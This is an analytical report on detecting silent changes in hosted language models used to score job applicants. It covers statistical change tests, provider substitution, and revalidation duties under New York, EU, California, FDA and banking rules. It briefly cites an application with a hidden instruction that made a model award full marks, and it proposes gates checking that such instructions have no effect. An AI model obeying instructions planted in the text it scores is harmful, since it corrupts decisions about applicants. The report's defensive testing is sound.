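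Gao and colleagues compared hosted Llama models with the weights that their developer, Meta, had published. Nobody outside the provider has the weights of a closed model, so the employer can use its reference sample to test only whether the model has changed since the reference date, not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

### How well the tests work

In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried to distinguish original models from versions that had been quantized (their weights were stored less precisely to save money) or that added a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, their test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it would typically miss about one alteration in four. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test detected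 every swap except some between closely related models. For example, it detected 76 percent of switches from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. A forced migration within a model family is therefore harder to detect than a change of provider.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model hosted by a particular company, across nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and no test cost more than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could change the answers. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

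Later researchers have monitored models continuously instead of testing them once. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that some providers return for the model's next word. It reports 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or roughly one per endpoint every two years if every endpoint was in the study for the whole period. Two providers declined to give details about the suspected changes, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so an employer that chooses an open-weight model is protected from such changes only if it also runs the model itself.

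*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which a model's leading answers are almost tied, so even a small change to the model shifts how often it gives each one. After collecting 50 reference answers per prompt, the researchers needed only three new answers a day, and they estimate that hourly monitoring would cost 52 cents per endpoint per year. One change they detected matches an entry in Together AI's changelog for January 29, 2026, when the company redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. That change does not seem to meet Together AI's present criteria for an upgrade. However, the researchers found suitable prompts for only 53 of 93 endpoints, and they searched at temperature zero, a setting that some providers no longer offer.

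Some of these tests are designed to detect fraud, whereas an employer wants to detect any change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test for catching a provider that secretly substitutes another model. The test flagged a different model 78 percent of the time, and the same model at a slightly different temperature only 8 percent of the time. It also flagged the same model 61 percent of the time after a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort. A fraud investigator would consider that close to a false alarm, but our employer wants to know about a change in reasoning effort because it can alter applicants' scores whether or not the provider is honest. *API-TAIL* (2026) also tries to separate substitution from an honest provider's choices of settings such as temperature and default instructions. Doing so requires a copy of the model's weights.

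A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is much harder to detect. If it answers a share ρ of requests with another model, the average difference between old and new answers is ρ times what it would be under full replacement, and D, a squared difference, is ρ² times its full-replacement value. If one request in ten goes to another model, D is therefore only 1 percent of that value. Accidents such as Anthropic's routing fault are hard to detect for the same reason. At a rate of 0.8 percent, about two of the employer's 250 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to stand out.

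*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest provider could recognize test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Testing with stored applications makes this difficult because they look like the employer's ordinary traffic. Caching can mislead the employer even when the provider is honest. If the provider saves answers and reuses them for repeated prompts, ten requests may return the same saved answer ten times, and the employer will mistake the lack of variation for stability.

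Passing a test is therefore limited evidence that no substitution has occurred. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. It warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller serves the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that methods relying only on a model's outputs or style are often not robust against realistic ways of disguising a substitution.

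### False alarms over many checks

A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate works well for a single check but badly for routine monitoring, because people soon stop investigating alarms that are usually false. Even if the model never changes, the employer should expect two or three false alarms a year from weekly tests and about 18 from daily tests.

The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable yearly risk by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 percent, a weekly test needs a threshold of 0.05 / 52, or about 0.00096, and a daily test needs 0.05 / 365, or about 0.00014. This works even though the checks share a reference sample and so are not independent.

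With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is just above the weekly threshold, so an employer that followed the recipe could never raise an alarm, however much the model had changed. Weekly checks need at least 1,039 shuffles and daily checks about 7,300. The extra shuffles take little computation and need no new answers from the model.

A stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect, so the employer needs more answers per check or has to combine evidence from several checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the second approach. It adds up the distances across a fixed set of prompts, calculates a p-value by shuffling, and accumulates the evidence over successive checks before it declares a change. In controlled trials, it detected changes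 of model family, version, quantization and serving software. Accumulating evidence is better suited to a small, lasting change than to one like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed within days. The employer should therefore also run a check during each hiring round, on the days when the pipeline is scoring applicants.

### Whether the change matters for the decision

The tests described so far check whether the model's outputs changed, but an employer mainly needs to know whether its decisions changed. The tests can detect a change in outputs that doesn't affect any decisions, and they can miss a change that does.

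If a model used to write "Score: 74. The reply is clear and polite" and now writes "Score: 74. Polite, clear reply", a comparison of the texts will soon flag the difference, although every applicant gets the same result. If the model instead keeps writing 200-word explanations in its old style but marks everyone five points lower, ordinary variation in the wording could easily hide the change, because replacing "74" with "69" changes only two characters out of more than a thousand.

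In Gao and colleagues' data on one set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints' answers accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some of the largest distances were between endpoints that both failed nearly every task, but in different ways.

The employer can fix much of this by replacing the full text with a 1 if the application clears the cutoff and a 0 if it doesn't. For each application, D then becomes (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new chances of passing. This measure ignores rewording, but it is sensitive only if the stored applications are close to the cutoff. If an application averages 71 and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4, it clears the cutoff of 70 about 60 percent of the time. If a new model scores applications two points lower, that falls to 40 percent, and with 25 such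 applications and ten runs of each, the drop would be unmistakable. Comparing the scores themselves also works for applications far from the cutoff.

Small groups need separate tests, because an average over the whole test set can hide a change that affects only them. Suppose the employer stores 100 applications, four of them from people with a career break, and runs each five times. A serving change then lowers those four scores by ten points each and leaves the rest alone, so the overall average falls by 0.4 points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 4, a test of the average would detect this about 35 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent threshold, and about 4 percent of the time at the weekly one. A test of the four applications alone would almost certainly detect it, because the ten-point drop is about eight times its standard error.

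That works only if the test set includes the group. If 4 percent of applicants have a career break and the employer picks 25 applications at random, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them has one. It is better to deliberately include several applications from each group that matters. Every extra group adds another comparison, however, so the employer has to lower its threshold again or accept more false alarms. Four applications also show only that the model now treats those four differently. To learn whether this holds for people with career breaks in general, and how it affects the validity of the scores, the employer needs a larger study than routine monitoring can provide.

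## What laws and regulators require when a model changes

If our support employer's monitoring shows that its model has changed, the employer may have a legal duty to collect new evidence, depending on which rules apply where it hires. Some rules require new evidence after a fixed time, others after a particular kind of change, and US medical device law lets a company get approval for future changes before it makes them. All of these rules work best when the company that must provide the evidence also controls the change, but companies that use hosted models often don't.

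### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Under the city's rules, that includes tools whose score counts for more than any other criterion, so the law would cover our employer's pipeline if it screened applicants for jobs in the city.

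The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, and the auditor doesn't have to examine whether scores predict job performance. An employer that scored applicants at random could comply, and its ratios would probably be close to 1.

If the employer has its pipeline audited in January and the provider replaces the model in April, neither the law nor the city's rules say whether the employer needs a new audit. That depends on whether the pipeline is still the tool that the auditor examined. The employer can argue that it is, because the pipeline does the same job and the law lets it rely on an audit for a year. But the law defines a tool as a computational process that produces a score or recommendation, and a different model is arguably a different process. The employer must also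 publish the date it began using the specific tool audited. If it had bought a different product in April, it would clearly have needed an audit first. The argument for a new audit is strong after a full replacement and weaker after a serving change, but the text doesn't settle either case.

A cautious employer could have the new model audited immediately. The city normally requires historical data from real use of the tool, which a new model doesn't have. But it allows test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. Stored applications rescored by the new model could serve as test data, as long as the published summary explained where the data came from.

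If the employer waits until the following January, the audit may combine results from the two models. Suppose the old model invited 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women, a ratio of 0.90, and the new one invites 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. If the old model scored applicants for nine months of the year and the new one for three, with equal numbers of applicants each month, the ratio for the whole year is 0.84. An auditor who didn't know about the replacement would report a ratio above four-fifths, although the current model's ratio is well below that.

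The audit can also miss a change because it doesn't use the employer's cutoff. For a tool that scores applicants, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the support employer's case, a new model that scored everyone five points lower reduced the ratio of invitation rates from 0.81 to 0.78. The median would also fall by five points, so the audit would report a ratio of about 0.88 for both models.

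Another weakness of a yearly date is that it isn't tied to when a system changes. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the grocery delivery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93 to 61 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed how people shopped. If a yearly assessment had been done that February, the next would have been eleven months away. A fixed date does at least ensure that someone eventually reassesses the system, even if nobody has noticed a change.

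### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and it must first be done before the system goes into use. For hiring systems, the company responsible for the system carries out the assessment without an outside inspector.

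A change is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the purpose for which the company assessed the system. Replacing the employer's model leaves the purpose the same, so the replacement is a substantial modification only if the assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance.

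A company probably can't avoid reassessment by writing in its first assessment that it will move to newer models as they come out. The Act requires a detailed description of any changes determined in advance, including the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, and a company can't describe in detail a model that doesn't exist yet.

The employer can find out whether the new model affects compliance only by testing it. Companies have to declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Suppose our employer has declared that its pipeline agrees with experienced supervisors on 85 percent of applications. If the new model agrees on 86 percent, compliance with that requirement may be unaffected, but if it agrees on 70 percent, the declaration is wrong. So the employer has to do a good part of a new assessment to learn whether the law requires one. The Act's preamble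 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A new scoring model will usually matter more to a hiring system than a new operating system does, which suggests that lawmakers would expect many model replacements to count as such changes.

The company responsible is the one that developed the hiring system and sells it, or uses it, under its own name. The Act calls this company the provider, but it is often not the company that provides the language model. The responsibility can also move:

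| Who changes the model | Who has to deal with the change |
|---|---|
| A software vendor, in a hiring system it sells | The vendor |
| An employer, in a system it built for itself | The employer |
| An employer, in a system it bought | The employer, which takes over the vendor's duties if the modification is substantial |
| The company that hosts the model, without telling anyone | Probably whoever was already responsible for the hiring system |

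An employer that buys a screening product and switches its model in a settings menu could therefore become responsible for the whole system. The original vendor would still have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

The last row of the table is the least certain. Under the Act, any "third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over responsibility for it. Read literally, this might make a company such as OpenAI responsible for every hiring system built on a model it alters. But the Act has separate rules for companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, which must agree in writing with the system's developer on the information and technical access the developer needs. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on them. Neither duty includes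 a fixed notice period before a model changes.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A system already in use when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which, according to the preamble, means essentially the same as a substantial modification. If our employer starts using its pipeline in 2026 and the model is retired in 2028, replacing the model could bring the pipeline under the Act for the first time. This gives employers a reason to delay upgrades or describe them as minor, although they can't delay for long if the model is hosted.

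### State rules on changed systems

California's privacy regulations, in effect since January 1, 2026, require many larger businesses to prepare a risk assessment if they use automated technology for decisions such as hiring. They must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, meaning one that creates new harms, makes known harms worse or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. The 45 days start when the change occurs, so an employer that discovers a material, unannounced model replacement after two months has already missed the deadline.

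The assessment covers risks to the people whose data the business uses. An employer could update the assessment correctly and still not know whether its new model predicts job performance.

California's employment regulations, in effect since October 2025, make bias testing relevant evidence when an applicant sues, but don't require employers to do it. They list the testing's "recency" and quality among the relevant factors. Even a recent test may provide little evidence about the model that rejected the applicant if it was done on a retired model. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which helps in a dispute if the data include the model version.

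Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, would have required a new impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. The 2024 text defined such a modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A provider's update is deliberate on the provider's part, even if the employer doesn't know about it. An accident like Anthropic's routing fault would not have counted.

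Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The rule applies whether or not the model has changed, because the employer is liable for the effects of whatever model is running. This gives employers a reason to keep monitoring their results, but the rule doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

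### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks have more experience than most employers with revalidating models, because they have long used statistical models to predict outcomes such as loan defaults. From 2011, supervisors advised banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the earlier guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which sets no fixed interval for validation. The timing and extent of validation now depend on several factors, including a model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. A bank might therefore run a few checks after a small correction to a minor model, but a full validation after rebuilding the model that sets its credit limits.

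A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A forced migration could create such a need.

The Federal Reserve also expects banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design and performance, and keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes. This comparison is close to criterion-related evidence and has the same drawback, since a bank may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay. But the bank can make it without the vendor's code or data, because it has its own records of who repaid.

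The guidance would help our earlier bank, which screens tellers with a language model, only by analogy. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore leaves out the models most likely to change during a validation study, although banks should still work out suitable controls for them. It also defines model risk in terms of financial losses, and a badly chosen teller would cause only a small loss. The supervisors planned to ask the public for information about generative and agentic AI. As of July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

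The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. This flexibility suits banks whose models differ greatly in importance, but a bank can't cite a clear rule when a vendor asks why it wants advance notice of an update.

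### Changes approved in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before it goes on sale. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, it generally has to submit the device again. Resubmission is slow for software that improves with new data, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

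FDA guidance, made final in December 2024, describes three parts of a predetermined change control plan. For a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the program on images from a new type of scanner. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, and test and release each new version, and what results a version has to achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks. For example, retraining might make the program better with the new scanner but worse with portable ones.

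Fixing the test in advance prevents the manufacturer from deciding afterward that a disappointing result is good enough. Suppose the protocol requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs the program finds to be at least 90 percent. If a new version finds 282 of 300, or 94 percent, the interval starts at about 91 percent and the version passes. If it finds 94 of 100, the rate is the same, but the interval starts at about 88 percent and the version fails. If a version passes, the manufacturer may release it without asking the FDA again.

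A silent change by an outside provider is hard to fit into any of the plan's three parts. The manufacturer can't describe a modification it doesn't know about. The protocol depends on the manufacturer testing a new version before patients rely on it, but a provider that replaces a hosted model has already released the new version. An impact assessment for an unspecified model change would have to cover almost any kind of error. If the device called a hosted model under an alias, a change to that model could take the device outside its approved plan without any action by the manufacturer.

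Medical device law deals with this problem partly through contracts. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Where applicable, the standard calls for a written agreement that a supplier will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether its product meets the agreed requirements. Facchini found no such promise in the public contracts of six model hosts and developers. A device manufacturer would have to negotiate one or run the model itself.

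A planned migration suits this kind of plan much better, because the manufacturer knows about it beforehand and can test the successor while the old model is still running. No US agency approves such plans for hiring, but an employer can still write one.

### The withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines

While other regulators were adding rules about changing systems, the US government began to withdraw its main rules on validating hiring procedures. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June 9 opinion that found the *Uniform Guidelines* unconstitutional, supplied the legal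 argument. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans employment discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer may protect itself by making decisions based on race, which is also illegal. It cites the city of New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this violated Title VII. In the office's view, unequal results should count only as evidence that an employer may have discriminated on purpose.

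The office therefore wants to make it easier for employers to defend a practice. An employer would only need to show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar procedures would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. The person suing would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that an alternative with less impact would work equally well.

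By that standard, the guidelines require far too much. The office counts 34 essential items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for content evidence, and 25 for construct evidence. It argues that these requirements are incomprehensible to a typical employer, expensive, and likely to discourage new hiring methods. It also objects that the guidelines require employers to trace the cause of a disparity themselves, when the law puts that burden on the person who sues.

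The office considers it intentional discrimination to adopt even a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance. Under its opinion, an employer could therefore be acting unlawfully if it went back to its old model solely because the new one invited fewer applicants from one group. The employer would have a stronger defense if it could show that the new model made a mistake, such as marking people down for a writing style that has nothing to do with the job. Evidence about validity would then matter for defending the correction as well as the model.

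SIOP opposes rescinding the guidelines. It describes them as a clear, research-supported framework for choosing people on merit, and argues that removing them without a replacement would undermine the executive order's aim. It also believes employers would face more legal challenges, be less certain how to defend themselves, and might make worse hiring decisions. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), denounced the agency's retreat from disparate-impact cases because more employers now use AI tools that can contain biases.

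The Office of Legal Counsel and SIOP disagree more about what the law should demand than about measurement. The Office doesn't dispute that a correlation with job performance is evidence that a test works, and SIOP's case for the guidelines doesn't depend on how courts read the Constitution. Both could accept that 34 items are too many for a small employer and that an unchecked model is a poor way to choose staff.

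So far, the withdrawal has been piecemeal. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring. Its interim rule took effect on July 31, with 60 days for public comment, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM kept the requirements that federal hiring procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. A federal agency that replaces a scoring model therefore still has to be able to show that the new scores relate to the job, but OPM's rules no longer refer it to the guidelines for how to do so.

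The EEOC's version matters more to private employers. The agency has split its rescission into two rules, as Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. One would remove the interpretive parts, which cover validation, and the EEOC planned to issue it without first seeking public comment. By October, the agency had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The other rule would remove the duty to keep validation documents and records of selection rates by race and sex, and must go through public comment. The EEOC's guidelines remain in place until a final rule takes effect.

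Rescinding the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, and the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes. If applicants show that a procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer has to prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, which a different statute covers. According to the National Law Review, employers would lose an accepted method of proving their case. Courts might keep using the guidelines' principles as good practice, or they might adopt the looser standard that the Justice Department favors.

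The guidelines' legal force is therefore a separate question from their scientific content. Rescission would remove the official conditions for borrowing a validity study from another employer and the warning against relying on a procedure's name, but it would not make a retired model's validity coefficient apply to its successor. Under the Justice Department's standard, our employer might successfully defend its new model in court by showing that it is reasonable to score applicants on how they answer an angry customer, even if the model's scores were unrelated to job performance.

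Records are the most important part of the old system for an employer to keep. An employer that stops recording selection rates and model versions will find it hard to tell whether a disparity began with the new model or was there before. A person suing would also find it hard to prove what caused the disparity, so some employers may see an advantage in keeping fewer records. The National Law Review warns against discarding them even if the duty to keep them ends, because they may be the employer's best evidence and destroying them can bring legal penalties.

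## What revalidation evidence a model change should need

Suppose our support employer's model provider announces that it will retire the model in 60 days, and the employer wants to switch to the recommended successor. The legal rules described above mostly cover when to reassess a pipeline and give much less guidance on what evidence is enough. Researchers and regulators disagree even about the timing, but the employer needs a rule it can follow within 60 days.

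### Five rules for when to collect new evidence

The strictest rule, full revalidation, requires the employer to repeat its whole validity study after every change. The employer then never has to guess which old results still apply. But the study needs about 150 hires and a year's wait for their performance ratings, so the provider may retire the new model before the results arrive. Applied literally, the rule would also require a new study after a typo correction in the job description.

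Audits at fixed intervals, such as New York City's yearly audit, are easy to budget for and eventually catch changes that nobody noticed. But if a provider is equally likely to change the model at any time of year, the employer will use the new one for six months on average before the next audit. Ours would score about 2,000 applications in that time. Monthly audits would cut this to about 170, but many of those audits would find nothing.

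Facchini proposes that an organization run a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed system fingerprint. The organization would use a pinned version where possible and record which model answered each request. It would keep its prompt and scoring rules on file so that it could tell a change in the model from a change in its own measurement. This approach suits the employer's forced migration, which has a date, but not serving changes, which providers often don't announce. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite degrees grew within five weeks although every response carried the same model name, so a version record would not have triggered an audit. Facchini also wants providers to announce changes and identify the exact version in every response, but these duties are still proposals.

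Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, which produces evidence that can still apply after any single model is replaced. Such an audit can show, for instance, whether language models tend to favor elite degrees. But the auditor has to test many models, and the findings cover only what those models have in common. Our employer can't use them to set a cutoff, because the size of the preference varied widely between models.

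Continuous monitoring can reduce the delay to days or hours. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, who reported that tools for continuous reassessment were expensive enough to make some uses of AI uneconomic. The tools also covered only parts of a system and found deviations only after they occurred. The interviews took place in late 2022, so the complaint about cost may be outdated. Even with cheaper tools, monitoring can quickly show that scores have changed, but not whether the new scores predict job performance.

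An employer can combine these rules by monitoring continuously, investigating any change it learns of, and setting a yearly date as a backstop. It still has to decide how much new evidence a given change requires, which depends on how much of the old evidence remains valid.

### When old evidence may be reused

Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, propose a rule for when evidence can be reused after a change. They wrote it for AI agents that save and reuse procedures that worked, but it also fits a hiring pipeline. Each piece of evidence supports a particular claim, and only under certain premises. After a change, the employer checks those premises and may reuse the evidence for that claim only if all of them still hold. If it can't tell whether a premise holds, the verdict is "unknown", and the evidence doesn't count in the pipeline's favor until someone confirms that the premise holds.

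For our employer, the verdicts might be:

| Old evidence | What it depends on | Verdict after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to customers is central to the job | The job | Reusable |
| Performance ratings of the 150 hires | The job and how supervisors rate | Reusable |
| Reliability tests at temperature zero | A setting the successor doesn't offer | Not reusable |
| A score of 70 marks acceptable work | The scale of the scores | Unknown |
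| Scores correlate with performance at 0.25 | How the scores rank people | Unknown |

A model's past failures remain relevant after it is replaced, even when they no longer apply directly. Suppose the old model once gave 95 points to an application that contained a hidden instruction to award full marks. This doesn't prove that the new model has the same weakness, but under the rule the employer must consider whether it might. Otherwise the employer could clear its record of known problems just by changing models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies this idea through a fixed set of test cases that includes past failures. The organization reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval method or much of the underlying document collection changes.

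Cho and Gupta illustrate the possible savings with an agent that reconciles invoices. It has passed 12 checks, three each on access rights, reading documents, calculating tax and keeping an audit log. A new version of the tax software then changes how amounts are rounded. Only the three tax checks depend on rounding, so the other nine results remain usable. If each check takes k hours and working out the dependencies takes h hours, the saving is 9k − h hours. With two-hour checks, working out the dependencies is worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 hours.

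The rule can fail when the list of premises is incomplete. In another of their examples, a test confirms that a backup file exists and is intact, but not that anyone can restore it. A database upgrade makes the backup useless without changing either tested property, so the old evidence wrongly passes the rule. This risk is greater with a new language model than with new tax software, because the model can affect every score in ways that nobody thought to list. Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they accept that existing methods might select the same checks given the same information.

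### Confirming the change and measuring noise

The employer can apply this reasoning in stages, starting with quick checks and gathering evidence that takes longer to collect when the change calls for it. It should first confirm what changed. That requires a record of which model, prompt and settings each pipeline uses, which many organizations lack. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI systems.

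If the cause is a broken parser, the employer can fix it, rescore the affected applications and keep relying on its old evidence. If the employer can't establish which model produced the scores, it should stop rejecting people automatically and treat the change as a replacement.

When a migration is planned, the employer can also require the new model to pass a set of tests before it scores anyone. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls such tests compatibility gates. The employer's gates might require that every response contain a readable score, that a blank application never pass, and that hidden instructions have no effect. If the model fails one, the procedure stops until the employer fixes the prompt or chooses another model. The paper's trial of these gates was only exploratory. The researchers collected answers from seven Claude models by hand through a web interface, where they couldn't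 fix the exact version or settings.

The employer then measures each model's run-to-run noise, for instance by scoring 100 stored applications ten times with each model. Suppose the old model's scores for the same application vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With our employer's applicants and a cutoff of 70, running the old model again would change the decision for about one applicant in ten. That rate is the baseline for judging disagreement between the two models. If the new model is noisier, the employer can average its scores over several runs.

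Low noise can also be a bad sign. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight models that scored machine learning research proposals. The newer Mistral model gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and could still list the flaws that separated good proposals from bad ones, so reading only its explanations would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and Yang would withhold a model if more than half of its scores are identical. That is a sensible threshold for our employer too, unless a new prompt restores the differences between scores. Rewording the prompt only partly restored them for Mistral.

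### The bridging study

If the new model passes these checks, the employer runs both versions on the same stored applications. It has to do this before the provider shuts down the old model, although a complete archive of old scores could partly replace new runs. The sample should include many applications near the cutoff because the résumé experiments showed that models differ most on close cases.

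Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each of three kinds of change. If all scores move up or down but the ranking stays the same, the user can recalibrate. If the ranking changes by more than it does between runs of the same version, the user should rescore everything with the new model or keep the old one. If the scores no longer distinguish between cases, as with Mistral, the user should not deploy the new model.

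About 200 test calls were enough to tell these apart, but not to measure the change accurately. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5 percent of decisions at a threshold changed in the small test, compared with 33 percent in the larger pool. Recalibration reduced the larger pool's figure to 19 percent. The ranking of the larger pool also changed in all three open-weight comparisons. After the model change, 37 to 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent were different, 12 to 35 percentage points more than when a single version was rerun. Recalibration would therefore not have preserved the old selections even for Qwen, whose scores had mostly just moved upward.

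A changed ranking can also be an improvement. The newer Gemma model replaced 39 percent of its predecessor's top group, but it also put an almost four times wider gap between sound and flawed proposals in a test set. The employer should treat a changed ranking as a reason to collect better evidence, not as proof that the new model is worse.

To find out which model is right, supervisors could read the applications on which the two disagree, without seeing the scores. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, reduce the amount of reading by using a small number of human judgments to calibrate an automated evaluation. They used this method to choose replacements for a commercial question-answering system that handles 5.3 million interactions a month. Our employer could have supervisors judge 100 contested applications and let another model judge the rest,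 correcting for how well it matches the supervisors. A supervisor's opinion of an application is still weaker evidence than the applicant's later performance.

### Testing whether decisions are equivalent

Suppose the employer runs 300 applications through both versions. The old model invites 78 people and the new one 69, because 22 lose an invitation and 13 gain one. The difference of three percentage points isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that nothing has changed. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one.

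An equivalence test can tell these apart. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to do this with two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. To show equivalence, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin.

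With a margin of three percentage points, our employer would fail this test, because the interval for the change in its invitation rate runs from a fall of 6.2 points to a rise of 0.2. That interval includes both no change and a fall larger than the margin, so the result is "unknown". Xu and Wu also distinguished "practically equivalent" from "inconclusive". In one of their comparisons, about a quarter of the questions remained inconclusive even after 50 runs per model.

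Using all 1,000 applications from the last quarter, the employer finds 72 lost invitations and 42 gained. The invitation rate again falls by three points, but the interval now runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points, so the new model clearly invites fewer people. Because the change is mainly a shift in the scoring scale, lowering the cutoff by about a point and a half restores the old invitation rate. The employer should have supervisors read applications near the new cutoff to check that they are acceptable, and should test the cutoff on different applications, since any cutoff looks good on the data used to choose it. Suppose another 1,000 applications show 59 lost invitations and 57 gained. The interval then runs from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 1.6, and the new version passes.

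If no decisions change, the employer can use a rule of thumb from drug safety. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when an event never occurs in n cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. With no changed decisions in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 40 of our employer's 4,000 applicants a year. Because of ordinary noise, finding no changed decisions is realistic mainly for minor serving changes and very consistent pipelines.

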